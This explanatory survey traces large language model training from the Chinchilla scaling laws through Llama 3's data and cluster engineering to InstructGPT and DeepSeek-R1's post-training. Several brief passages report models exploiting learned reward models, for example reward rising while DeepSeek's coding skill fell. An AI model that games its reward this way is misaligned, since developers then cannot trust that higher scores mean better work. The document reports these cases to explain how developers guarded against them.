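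Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reconsidered this choice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They suspected that the earlier experiments had mishandled the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through, before the rate had come down. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. The experiments therefore made short runs look worse than they were, which helped distort the recommended balance between model size and data.

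Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and matched the schedule to the length of each run. They used three methods to find the best division of compute:

1. They trained each of a range of model sizes for four different lengths of time. For every amount of compute they picked out the run with the lowest loss, and noted its size and number of tokens.
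2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. Plotted against size, the losses for one budget form a valley, because a small model has too few parameters and a large one sees too few tokens. The bottom of the valley gives the best size.
3. They fitted one formula for the loss to the results of all the runs, and calculated the best division from it.

The best model size grows in proportion to C^0.50 by the first method, C^0.49 by the second and C^0.46 by the third, where C is training compute. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated C^0.73. With an exponent of 0.50, ten times as much compute should go to a model 3.2 times as large, trained on 3.2 times as much data. In practice this came to about 20 training tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

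### Gopher and Chinchilla in the formula

The formula of the third method is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss due to the limited size of the model, and the third is the loss due to limited training data.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and nearly five times as many tokens. The formula gives these losses:

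| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens, D | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size, A/N^α | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data, B/D^β | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Gopher, but its extra data lowers it by 0.088. The 6ND estimate of training compute is 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. Cutting Chinchilla's data to 1.2 trillion tokens to match Gopher's compute would raise its predicted loss by only 0.007.

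As expected, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%, doing better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%. It also took less computation to run, because it had a quarter as many parameters.

Some of Chinchilla's lead may have come from factors other than its balance of size and data. Both networks had 80 layers and the same basic design, but Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer, split text slightly differently and stored a more precise copy of its parameters. In an experiment at 680 million parameters, the newer optimizer and the more precise copy together clearly lowered the loss. Chinchilla's larger training set could also have contained more of the test material, and Hoffmann and colleagues give less weight to the tests where they thought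 this likely.

### The corrected constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found an error in the third method. They recovered 240 data points from a published chart by reading each point's position and converting its colour into a loss. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

Besiroglu and colleagues trace the difference to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explains why the original margins of error were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required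 about 600,000 training runs.

With the corrected constants, Gopher's predicted loss from limited data is 0.132 and Chinchilla's is 0.075. Their total predicted losses are 2.00 and 1.97, so Chinchilla's predicted advantage is 0.026, down from 0.057 with the original constants. The correction also changes the prediction for an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens, from slightly worse than Chinchilla to better.

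Correcting the constants did not change the practical advice. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter at this scale, which disagreed with the other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The corrected constants imply about 20. They are still uncertain, because one of them, 2085.43, has a standard error of 1293.

### Tokens, clusters and small runs

The new balance reduced compute 3.7-fold, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, but required far more text. By the first method, a model of GPT-3's size would need 3.7 trillion tokens, more than seven times what OpenAI had prepared for GPT-3, and a trillion-parameter model would need 21 trillion. DeepMind had already gone through its main web collection more than once to train Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues called for more attention to collecting data, and suspected that larger datasets would help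 only if their quality was high.

A frontier result now required trillions of usable tokens and a cluster that could process them. A research group with eight GPUs could no longer test a new architecture against the best current models, as Vaswani and colleagues had done in 2017.

Developers also began using small training runs to decide how large their largest model should be and how long to train it, because they could usually afford to train that model only once. The largest runs in the Chinchilla paper's second method used about 1/190 of the compute used to train Gopher.

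The forecasts can fail. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were far smaller than the ones later built on their advice, and a detail of the learning-rate schedule contributed to wrong choices in some of the most expensive training runs of the time. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the smaller runs in the original data and used it to predict the results of the larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The fitting method is still "widely used", according to *Ambiguous Fits* (2026).

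### Why developers now use more tokens

The Chinchilla ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute used to run the model afterwards. By the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size would match its loss after training on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or just over 100 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute, but each token it processed for users would take half as much. The smaller model would use less compute overall once it had processed about 2.5 trillion tokens for users.

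Developers who expect many users therefore train smaller models for longer. The larger Olmo 3 model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter in pretraining alone. Developers of closed models rarely publish the numbers needed to calculate this ratio. The best ratio for training also depends on the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues in which the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data.

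## Llama 3: data and cluster engineering

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3, a family of open models with up to 405 billion parameters. Its paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), was the fullest public account of a large training run at the time. A year earlier, OpenAI had omitted GPT-4's size, hardware and training data from the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing competition and safety.

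Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens with up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The 6ND formula gives a training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the published figure. This is almost 50 times the compute of the largest Llama 2 model, because the new model had about six times as many parameters and was trained on about nine times as many tokens. It scored 87.3% on MMLU, compared with 85.1% for GPT-4 and 89.1% for OpenAI's newer GPT-4o.

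### A deliberately ordinary network

Meta's team kept a standard dense Transformer, in which every token passes through all the parameters. They preferred it to a mixture of experts because they wanted training to be as stable as possible, and they chose fairly simple post-training methods for the same reason. They made four small changes to the Llama 2 design:

- The 128 attention computations in each layer share 8 sets of keys and values. This cuts the memory that the model needs for earlier tokens while it writes.
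- A mask blocks attention between unrelated documents in the same training sequence. It made little difference in ordinary pretraining but mattered for very long sequences.
- A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens raises the average English token from 3.17 to 3.94 characters, so the same number of tokens holds 24% more text.
- A new setting for the position encoding suits longer inputs.

The team attributes its gains mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale. This is partly true by construction, since an architecture that hardly changed could not have contributed much. The paper has no run of the same size with another design, so it doesn't show how much a mixture of experts would have added. DeepSeek used a mixture of experts in V3 five months later, and Meta later adopted the design too. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026)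 describes a hardware fault that corrupted one expert in a Meta model with 2 trillion parameters.

To choose the model's size, the team trained small models on budgets of up to 10²² FLOP and fitted a formula for the best number of training tokens:

D = 0.29 × C^0.53.

"The Llama 3 Herd of Models" extrapolated its scaling law 3,800-fold in compute and arrived at 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Readers can't reproduce this forecast from the rounded constants in the paper, which give only about 10.5 trillion tokens at the same budget. An exponent of about 0.538 would give the published figure. An error in the forecast would have had little effect on performance, because performance becomes less sensitive to model size as the compute budget grows.

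### From web pages to training tokens

Meta's team wrote their own program to extract the useful text from HTML pages and leave out the menus and advertisements. It kept the hidden descriptions of images because many sites show a formula as a picture and put the formula itself in the description. The team also removed Markdown formatting after finding that it harmed models trained mostly on web text.

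They then removed duplicates at three levels. They kept only the latest version of each page. They found near-identical documents with MinHash, which compares short fingerprints instead of whole texts. Finally, they deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. This removed menus and cookie warnings but also some good text that was common. They kept the rule because trial models did better with it.

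The team used simple rules to remove error logs, adult pages and documents with very unusual mixtures of tokens, then applied quality classifiers. One fast classifier identified the kind of text that Wikipedia cites. To build another, the team described their quality requirements to Llama 2, had it label whether each document in a sample met them, and trained a much smaller model on those labels to classify the rest. They used similar classifiers to find code and mathematics.

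The team also sorted pages by subject so they could cut back topics overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. They trained several small models on each candidate mixture, predicted how a large model would do on it, and checked the most promising mixture with a larger run. They settled on about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% non-English text. During the main run, they added more non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages, and used less of some material that had proved to be poor.

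The last stage was annealing, in which the learning rate falls to zero while the share of high-quality data rises. According to the paper, it covered the final 40 million tokens. Each training step used 16 million tokens by then, so annealing would have lasted fewer than three steps. That figure is probably a misprint, perhaps for 40 billion, the amount the team used in related tests.

The Llama 3 team measured the value of small datasets by annealing a half-trained model with 8 billion parameters on 40 billion tokens, 30% from the new dataset and 70% from the usual mixture. This took less compute than running a set of scaling experiments for every dataset.

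Meta also tried annealing on the training questions from two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8k and MATH. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on GSM8k and 6.4% on MATH, but the 405-billion-parameter model barely improved, so a benefit from data in a small model can disappear in a larger one.

The essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that models do well on the tasks they train on, and that gaps in their abilities come from gaps in their data. The largest Llama 3 model didn't need practice questions from these two tests, which counts against a simple version of that view. But a quarter of its ordinary training data was mathematics and reasoning, so it had still trained on plenty of related material.

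### DataComp-LM: changing only the training text

Meta increased scale and improved data at the same time, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) designed *DataComp-LM*, a benchmark that isolates the effect of the data. They extracted 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and fixed the network, training code and settings at each of five scales. Participants may change only the training text. Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments, with models of 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

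Their main score averages 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect answers. These are some of the comparisons:

| Choice | Model size | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction: Common Crawl's own, or a stricter program | 1.4 billion | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| Filtering: rules alone, or rules and a classifier | 1.4 billion | 27.5 | 30.2 |
| Classifier's model of good text: GPT-3's sources, or instructions and explanations | 6.9 billion | 37.5 | 41.0 |
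| Share of documents kept: 20%, or 10% | 6.9 billion | 38.7 | 41.0 |
| Filtered web text: alone, or with Wikipedia, books and other sources | 1.4 billion | 31.1 | 29.9 |

The best classifier was a simple one that compared short word sequences. Its examples of good text were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. It scored 30.2, compared with 28.6 for asking a language model whether each document was helpful. Human judgements of quality were also of little use for choosing training text.

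Li and colleagues compared their collection with FineWeb-Edu, which *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes as 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text filtered from a 15-trillion-token web collection. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 280 billion tokens scored 37.3% on MMLU with FineWeb-Edu and 50.8% with the new collection. Removing the text in the new collection that overlapped with MMLU did not lower the score.

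A longer run, on 2.6 trillion tokens, reached 63.7%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 66.2% with 6.6 times the compute. This second comparison is harder to interpret because the longer run added code and mathematics data and changed the training schedule, and its model was still weaker in both subjects.

Datasets ranked in nearly the same order whether they were used to train small or large models. Results from the smallest models had a correlation of 0.84 with results from 6.9-billion-parameter models, rising to 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion parameters. This supports Meta's use of small trials, although Llama 3's main training run used more than 6,000 times the compute of these 6.9-billion-parameter runs.

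In the 2026 experiment by Patel and Han, better data brought a larger gain than better model recipes. DataComp-LM therefore probably measured the larger source of improvement, at least in small models. Neither experiment shows that the same filters would be best for a frontier model, which may need more text than a strict filter leaves.

### Splitting one model over 16,384 GPUs

At two bytes per parameter, the largest Llama 3 model takes up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Training needs several times more space for gradients and for the optimizer's records. Meta's team divided the work in four ways:

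- Tensor parallelism splits each matrix among the eight GPUs of a server, which exchange partial results inside every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism gives successive groups of layers to 16 different stages, like stations on an assembly line.
- Data parallelism runs 128 such pipelines on different text and combines their gradients after each step.
- Context parallelism splits a single long sequence among GPUs. The team used it only when training on very long inputs.

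For most of the run, this came to 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest connections, so it stays within a server. The 128 data-parallel groups can tolerate more delay when exchanging results, so they can use slower links across the building.

A pipeline wastes time while it fills and empties. The ratio of idle time to working time is

(P − 1) / (V × M),

where P is the number of stages, V the number of separate blocks of layers at each stage, and M the number of small batches that pass through. With 16 stages, 16 batches and one block per stage, the ratio is 15/16, so the GPUs are idle for almost as long as they work. With four blocks per stage it falls to 15/64, or 23%.

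Adding GPUs brings diminishing returns, partly because each pipeline gets less work when the total batch size stays fixed. When the Llama 3 team went from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384, they kept the total batch at 16 million tokens, so each pipeline received half as many sequences. Useful arithmetic fell from 43% to 41% of the chips' theoretical peak.

The first stage also has to turn tokens into vectors, and the last has to turn vectors into predictions, so the team removed one layer from each to even out the load. The layout of the cluster, rather than an architecture decision, would explain why the network has 126 layers and not 128.

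At the measured speed of 400 trillion operations per second per GPU, the run needed about 26 million GPU-hours, which would take 67 days on all 16,384 GPUs with no interruptions.

### An unexpected stop every three hours

The GPUs work in step, so when one fails the whole job may have to stop. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to update software. The other 419 had these causes:

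| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs and their memory | 268 | 64.0% |
| Software | 56 | 13.4% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a machine | 32 | 7.6% |
| Other parts of a server | 21 | 5.0% |
| Unexplained communication timeouts | 7 | 1.7% |

Meta's own figure for the first row, 58.7%, is wrong because the paper gives the wrong percentage for faulty GPUs, the largest single cause. It lists them as 148 interruptions and 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%.

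The mean time between unexpected failures was

54 × 24 hours / 419 = 3.1 hours.

If failures come at random, the chance of a full day without one is e^(−24/3.1), or about 1 in 2,300. The individual GPUs were fairly reliable. The job had one unexpected interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours, which is nearly six years of running time for a single GPU.

To limit the damage, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which the job can resume. Suppose it saves one every T seconds, each save stops training for s seconds, and failures come every M seconds on average. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so the share of time lost is about

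s/T + T/(2M).

The share of time lost is smallest when the interval between saves is T = √(2sM), where s is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. Each GPU saved at most 4 gigabytes, so a full save was at most 66 terabytes. Meta's storage could take in 7 terabytes a second at its peak, so a save would last about 10 seconds. With M at 3.1 hours, the best interval is about 8 minutes and the loss is about 4%. Saving only once an hour would lose 16%.

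Finding the fault and restarting also take time. Meta reports that useful training filled more than 90% of the period, so all the losses, including repeated work, came to less than 130 hours, or an average of under 17 minutes per interruption.

With eight or nine interruptions a day, engineers could hardly have kept up that pace by hand. Automatic systems handled all but three of the interruptions, which needed significant manual help. The team also wrote tools to find GPUs that were still working but had become slow, since a single slow GPU could hold up thousands of others. Midday heat reduced the cluster's speed by 1 to 2%.

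### The OPT-175B logbook

Meta had far more trouble with a much smaller cluster in 2021 and 2022, when it trained OPT-175B, an open model about the size of GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, published the run's logbook along with the model. They used 992 GPUs of an older type. Over two months, hardware failures forced them to restart the job by hand at least 35 times and remove more than 100 machines from service. They estimate that the job also restarted automatically more than 70 times. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) counts more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period of the logbook.

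In total, the hardware restarts came an estimated once every 14 hours, or once per 14,000 GPU-hours. Llama 3's training run averaged almost four times as many GPU-hours between unexpected failures of any kind, but it still stopped more often because its cluster was more than 16 times as large.

For each manual restart, the OPT staff paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspicious ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. Manual recovery was normal at the time. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) notes that existing training software could not recover by itself, so developers often took turns being on call.

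Zhang and colleagues also had to intervene in OPT-175B's training because the loss repeatedly shot up. They lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also briefly tried another optimizer, and had already excluded some text collections that seemed to make training unstable. Llama 3's loss rarely jumped, and its team never had to intervene. Meta had chosen a dense network for stability, but OPT-175B was dense too, so the improvement must have had other causes.

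Smaller projects also have hardware failures, but less often. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, with hardware trouble almost every week. At Llama 3's failure rate, a cluster of that size would be interrupted every 4.4 days. The K2 team kept four spare servers ready and swapped one in whenever a machine failed.

### Clusters of 32,000 and 100,000 GPUs

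After Llama 3, Meta ran a larger job on about 32,000 GPUs, where Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The rate for Llama 3 was 3.8, counting unexpected failures and assuming eight GPUs per server. The later job spent 95 to 97% of its time on useful training, so lost time averaged roughly five to eight minutes per interruption. ByteDance also achieved 97% over three months on 9,600 GPUs, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025).

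The remaining faults can be harder to find because some chips make wrong calculations without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by these miscalculations to seven machines, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly took on enormous values.

At 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes and a restart of up to 10 minutes, which could leave only 44% of the time for training. To reduce this loss, they divide the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, each with its own copy of the model. When a machine fails, only its group restarts, while the others continue training. The returning group copies the current state from neighbouring groups and contributes nothing to the training step in which it catches up. On 98,000 GPUs, this shortened the delay to 3 minutes and raised useful training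 time to 80%. They tested the effect on model quality with only 256 GPUs and extrapolated from those results.

The 18-minute figure doesn't follow from the data on the smaller cluster. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes, and the old method would already allow training 80% of the time. Failures every 18 minutes require a rate per server almost three times as high. A new cluster spread over several buildings might well be that unreliable, but the benefit of the new method depends heavily on that higher rate.

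Reinforcement learning needs the same kind of protection, but providing it is more complicated because different GPUs do different jobs. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) presents software that can restart the GPUs for each job separately and keep the answers already in progress.

### GPT-4's contributor list

OpenAI disclosed little about how it built GPT-4, but it did publish a long list of who worked on what. Under pretraining, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* has six lists of names besides that of the team leaders:

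| Heading | Names |
|---|---|
| Data | 36 |
| Training run babysitting | 24 |
| Optimization and architecture | 15 |
| Distributed training infrastructure | 14 |
| Compute cluster scaling | 10 |
| Hardware correctness | 8 |

These 107 entries refer to 68 people. Excluding the babysitters, who monitored the run, 25 different people are listed under the three infrastructure headings. Another 39 names are listed under the dataset heading for reinforcement learning and alignment. For GPT-3, OpenAI had credited two people with the training data and two with network design. Both groups grew, but the data group grew much more, even if all 15 people under "Optimization and architecture" are counted as working on architecture.

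The list is good evidence that data and infrastructure had become large, specialised jobs by 2023. It is much weaker evidence of how staff divided their time, because someone who helped for a week and someone who worked for two years each count as one name. Two of the 36 people under data also appear under legal work, and seven of the 15 under optimization and architecture also helped monitor the training run. Only two of the 18 pretraining leaders have "architecture" in their titles, and both were also responsible for data.

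The list also doesn't show how valuable each kind of work was. One good change to the network might have saved more compute than the work of a dozen people filtering data. Architecture work also continued outside the main pretraining team. Seven people did architecture research for GPT-4's image input, and one person led the work on attention for long texts. Later contributor lists may be less helpful. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists its contributors alphabetically instead of by the work they did.

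## From InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1: the growth of post-training

A base model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 further to carry out such requests and called the result InstructGPT, which they described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The word "post-training" caught on later. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell University in November, traces it to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public when it released GPT-4 in 2023.

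### InstructGPT's three steps

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors on the basis of a screening test. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several answers from best to worst. A separate network with 6 billion parameters, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the answers they preferred.
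3. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts and the reward model scored the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then made high-scoring answers more likely.

Ranking gets a lot of information out of each prompt, because nine ranked answers contain 36 pairs. For each pair the reward model's loss is

−ln σ(r_w − r_l), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

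where r_w is the score of the preferred answer and r_l the score of the other one. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.693. If the preferred answer leads by 2, the loss falls to 0.127.

A model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of writing better answers. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward that grows as the model's answers differ more from those of the fine-tuned model. They also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the third step, because without it the model got worse at several public tests of reading comprehension and translation.

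### Why labellers preferred the smaller model

InstructGPT had the same architecture as GPT-3, but on customers' prompts the contractors preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers.

The extra training took little compute. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). For the largest InstructGPT model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together 1.8% of the pretraining compute. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on this kind of training would be more cost-effective than training larger models.

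The result doesn't mean the small model knew as much as the large one. About 57% of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where an answer that attempts the task easily beats one that doesn't. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The preference itself seems sound, though, because a second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, ranked the models in much the same way.

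Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Both versions did slightly worse than the model trained only to imitate contractors' answers to 13,000 prompts, so the choice of examples mattered more than their number. The public collections consisted largely of classification and question answering because those tasks are easy to score automatically, but they made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

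### Tülu 3 and answers that a program can check

A reward model imitates human judgement imperfectly. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, or a program has a set of tests, ordinary software can check whether the model succeeded. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses this check instead of a reward model. Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, credits the name to the Tülu 3 project, which he worked on in 2024.

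According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, the Tülu 3 team tried to match Meta's post-training from the same Llama base model, and published their data and findings. Because the base model was the same, any difference in the results had to come from post-training. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes the open recipes of 2024 as having the same three stages as Olmo 3 a year later. They used direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model, to learn from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

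OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. In September 2024, OpenAI published charts showing that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per answer. Four months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) explained in detail how DeepSeek had trained a model that matched o1 on such problems. *Nature* later published the paper.

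### Scoring answers against one another

PPO usually needs a value model, a second network about as large as the one being trained, to predict the final reward from a partial answer. The value model takes a lot of memory. Its prediction is also difficult when the answer contains long reasoning, because later steps may contradict earlier ones.

DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does without the value model. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's score counts only in comparison with the rest of the group. If r_i is the score of answer i, its advantage is

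A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers, and each scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong:

| Correct answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
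| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 of 4 | 0 or 1 | 0 | none | none |

Training strongly reinforces a correct answer to a question the model usually gets wrong. If the model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong, it learns nothing from that question, so the developer has to find questions that the model solves only some of the time.

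The full method limits how far one update can go. Let ρ_i be the new probability of answer i divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO maximises the group's average of

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i),

minus a small penalty for drifting from a reference model. The clip function replaces a value outside the two limits with the nearest limit. In the first row of the table, a correct answer that has become 20% more likely contributes 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. Once ρ_i passes 1 + ε, making that answer still more likely brings no further gain. For the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the team set ε to 10. They found that a low limit removed the learning signal from many tokens, and that a high one could make training unstable.

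With its usual settings, PPO did much worse than GRPO in a test on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, but it did almost as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit was therefore that it needed less memory and tuning.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek first applied this method to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without training it on worked examples beforehand. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 answers apiece, so the model wrote about 5.3 million answers in total. It received one reward for a correct result and another for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning problems because models tend to exploit them during long training runs.

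The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American high-school math competition. Generating many answers to each problem and taking the most common one raised its score to 86.7%. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent.

Guo and colleagues call a sudden rise in the model's use of "wait" an "aha moment" and attribute it to the model's own development. The timing suggests that the training settings played a part. "Wait" became common after step 8,000. At step 8,200, the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and answer length jumped.

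The gains probably did not come from memorised answers. DeepSeek's filter removed about six million mathematical texts that overlapped with test questions, although it could not catch paraphrases. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on China's 2024 high-school mathematics olympiad, which took place after the base model's training data cutoff. The ordinary DeepSeek-V3 scored 43.2%.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was a poor product. It mixed English with Chinese, its reasoning was hard to read, and it often ignored instructions about format. DeepSeek therefore started again from the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

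1. The team collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions. Human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in a more natural style, and the base model learned from the results.
2. Reinforcement learning followed on mathematics, code, science and logic, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. The improved model answered a large set of questions several times, and the team kept only correct answers. They added examples of writing, translation and other tasks, which made about 800,000 examples in all, and fine-tuned the base model on them.
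4. A second round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with general requests, for which learned reward models judged helpfulness and safety.

The scores after each stage show what it contributed:

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
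| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Aider (code editing) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

R1 scored only slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME and lower on GPQA. Nearly all the benefit of its longer training recipe was in usefulness. Stage 1 made the model better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points, which later stages recovered.

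Stage 4 ran for 1,700 steps, but the team used the learned reward models only in the last 400. When the team used them for longer, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives another reason for the order: training on preferences is safe only once a model's reasoning is secure.

### Questions, test cases and graders

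The reinforcement learning algorithm takes up a few lines of mathematics, and most of the work went into assembling the training data. DeepSeek collected 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 8,000 software bugs, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way of checking them.

Even programming problems needed preparation, because a weak set of tests would have rewarded the model for faulty programs. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two competition websites that do not publish their test cases, so it used an earlier DeepSeek model to write programs that generated new ones. The team discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that known wrong solutions failed.

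To train the helpfulness reward model, the team had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. In 2022, OpenAI's contractors had made these comparisons for InstructGPT. Stage 3 used 800,000 examples, about 60 times as many as the contractors had written, and models wrote most of them. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled 4.3 billion, or 0.03% of the 14.8 trillion tokens used in pretraining.

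*DeepSeek-R1* lists 18 core contributors and their roles. Ten led work on data, rewards and evaluation for particular subjects, and six built the training system. The other two worked mainly on the first reinforcement learning experiments and on data labelling. Some of the 18 also developed GRPO, but none is credited with a new network design. The project began with a finished base model, so this is to be expected, and the list doesn't show how DeepSeek divided its staff as a whole.

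The training system had four parts, one each for generating answers, running the reward models, checking answers by rule, and updating the parameters. Running tests on code is slow, so the system did it while the GPUs were generating other answers. It sped up generation by using a component of DeepSeek-V3's architecture that predicts several tokens at once.

### The share of compute

Developers' own figures allow a rough comparison of post-training with pretraining:

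| Model | Post-training | Pretraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 65 petaflop/s-days | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 5,000 GPU-hours | 2,664,000 GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | 147,000 GPU-hours | 2,664,000 GPU-hours | 5.5% |
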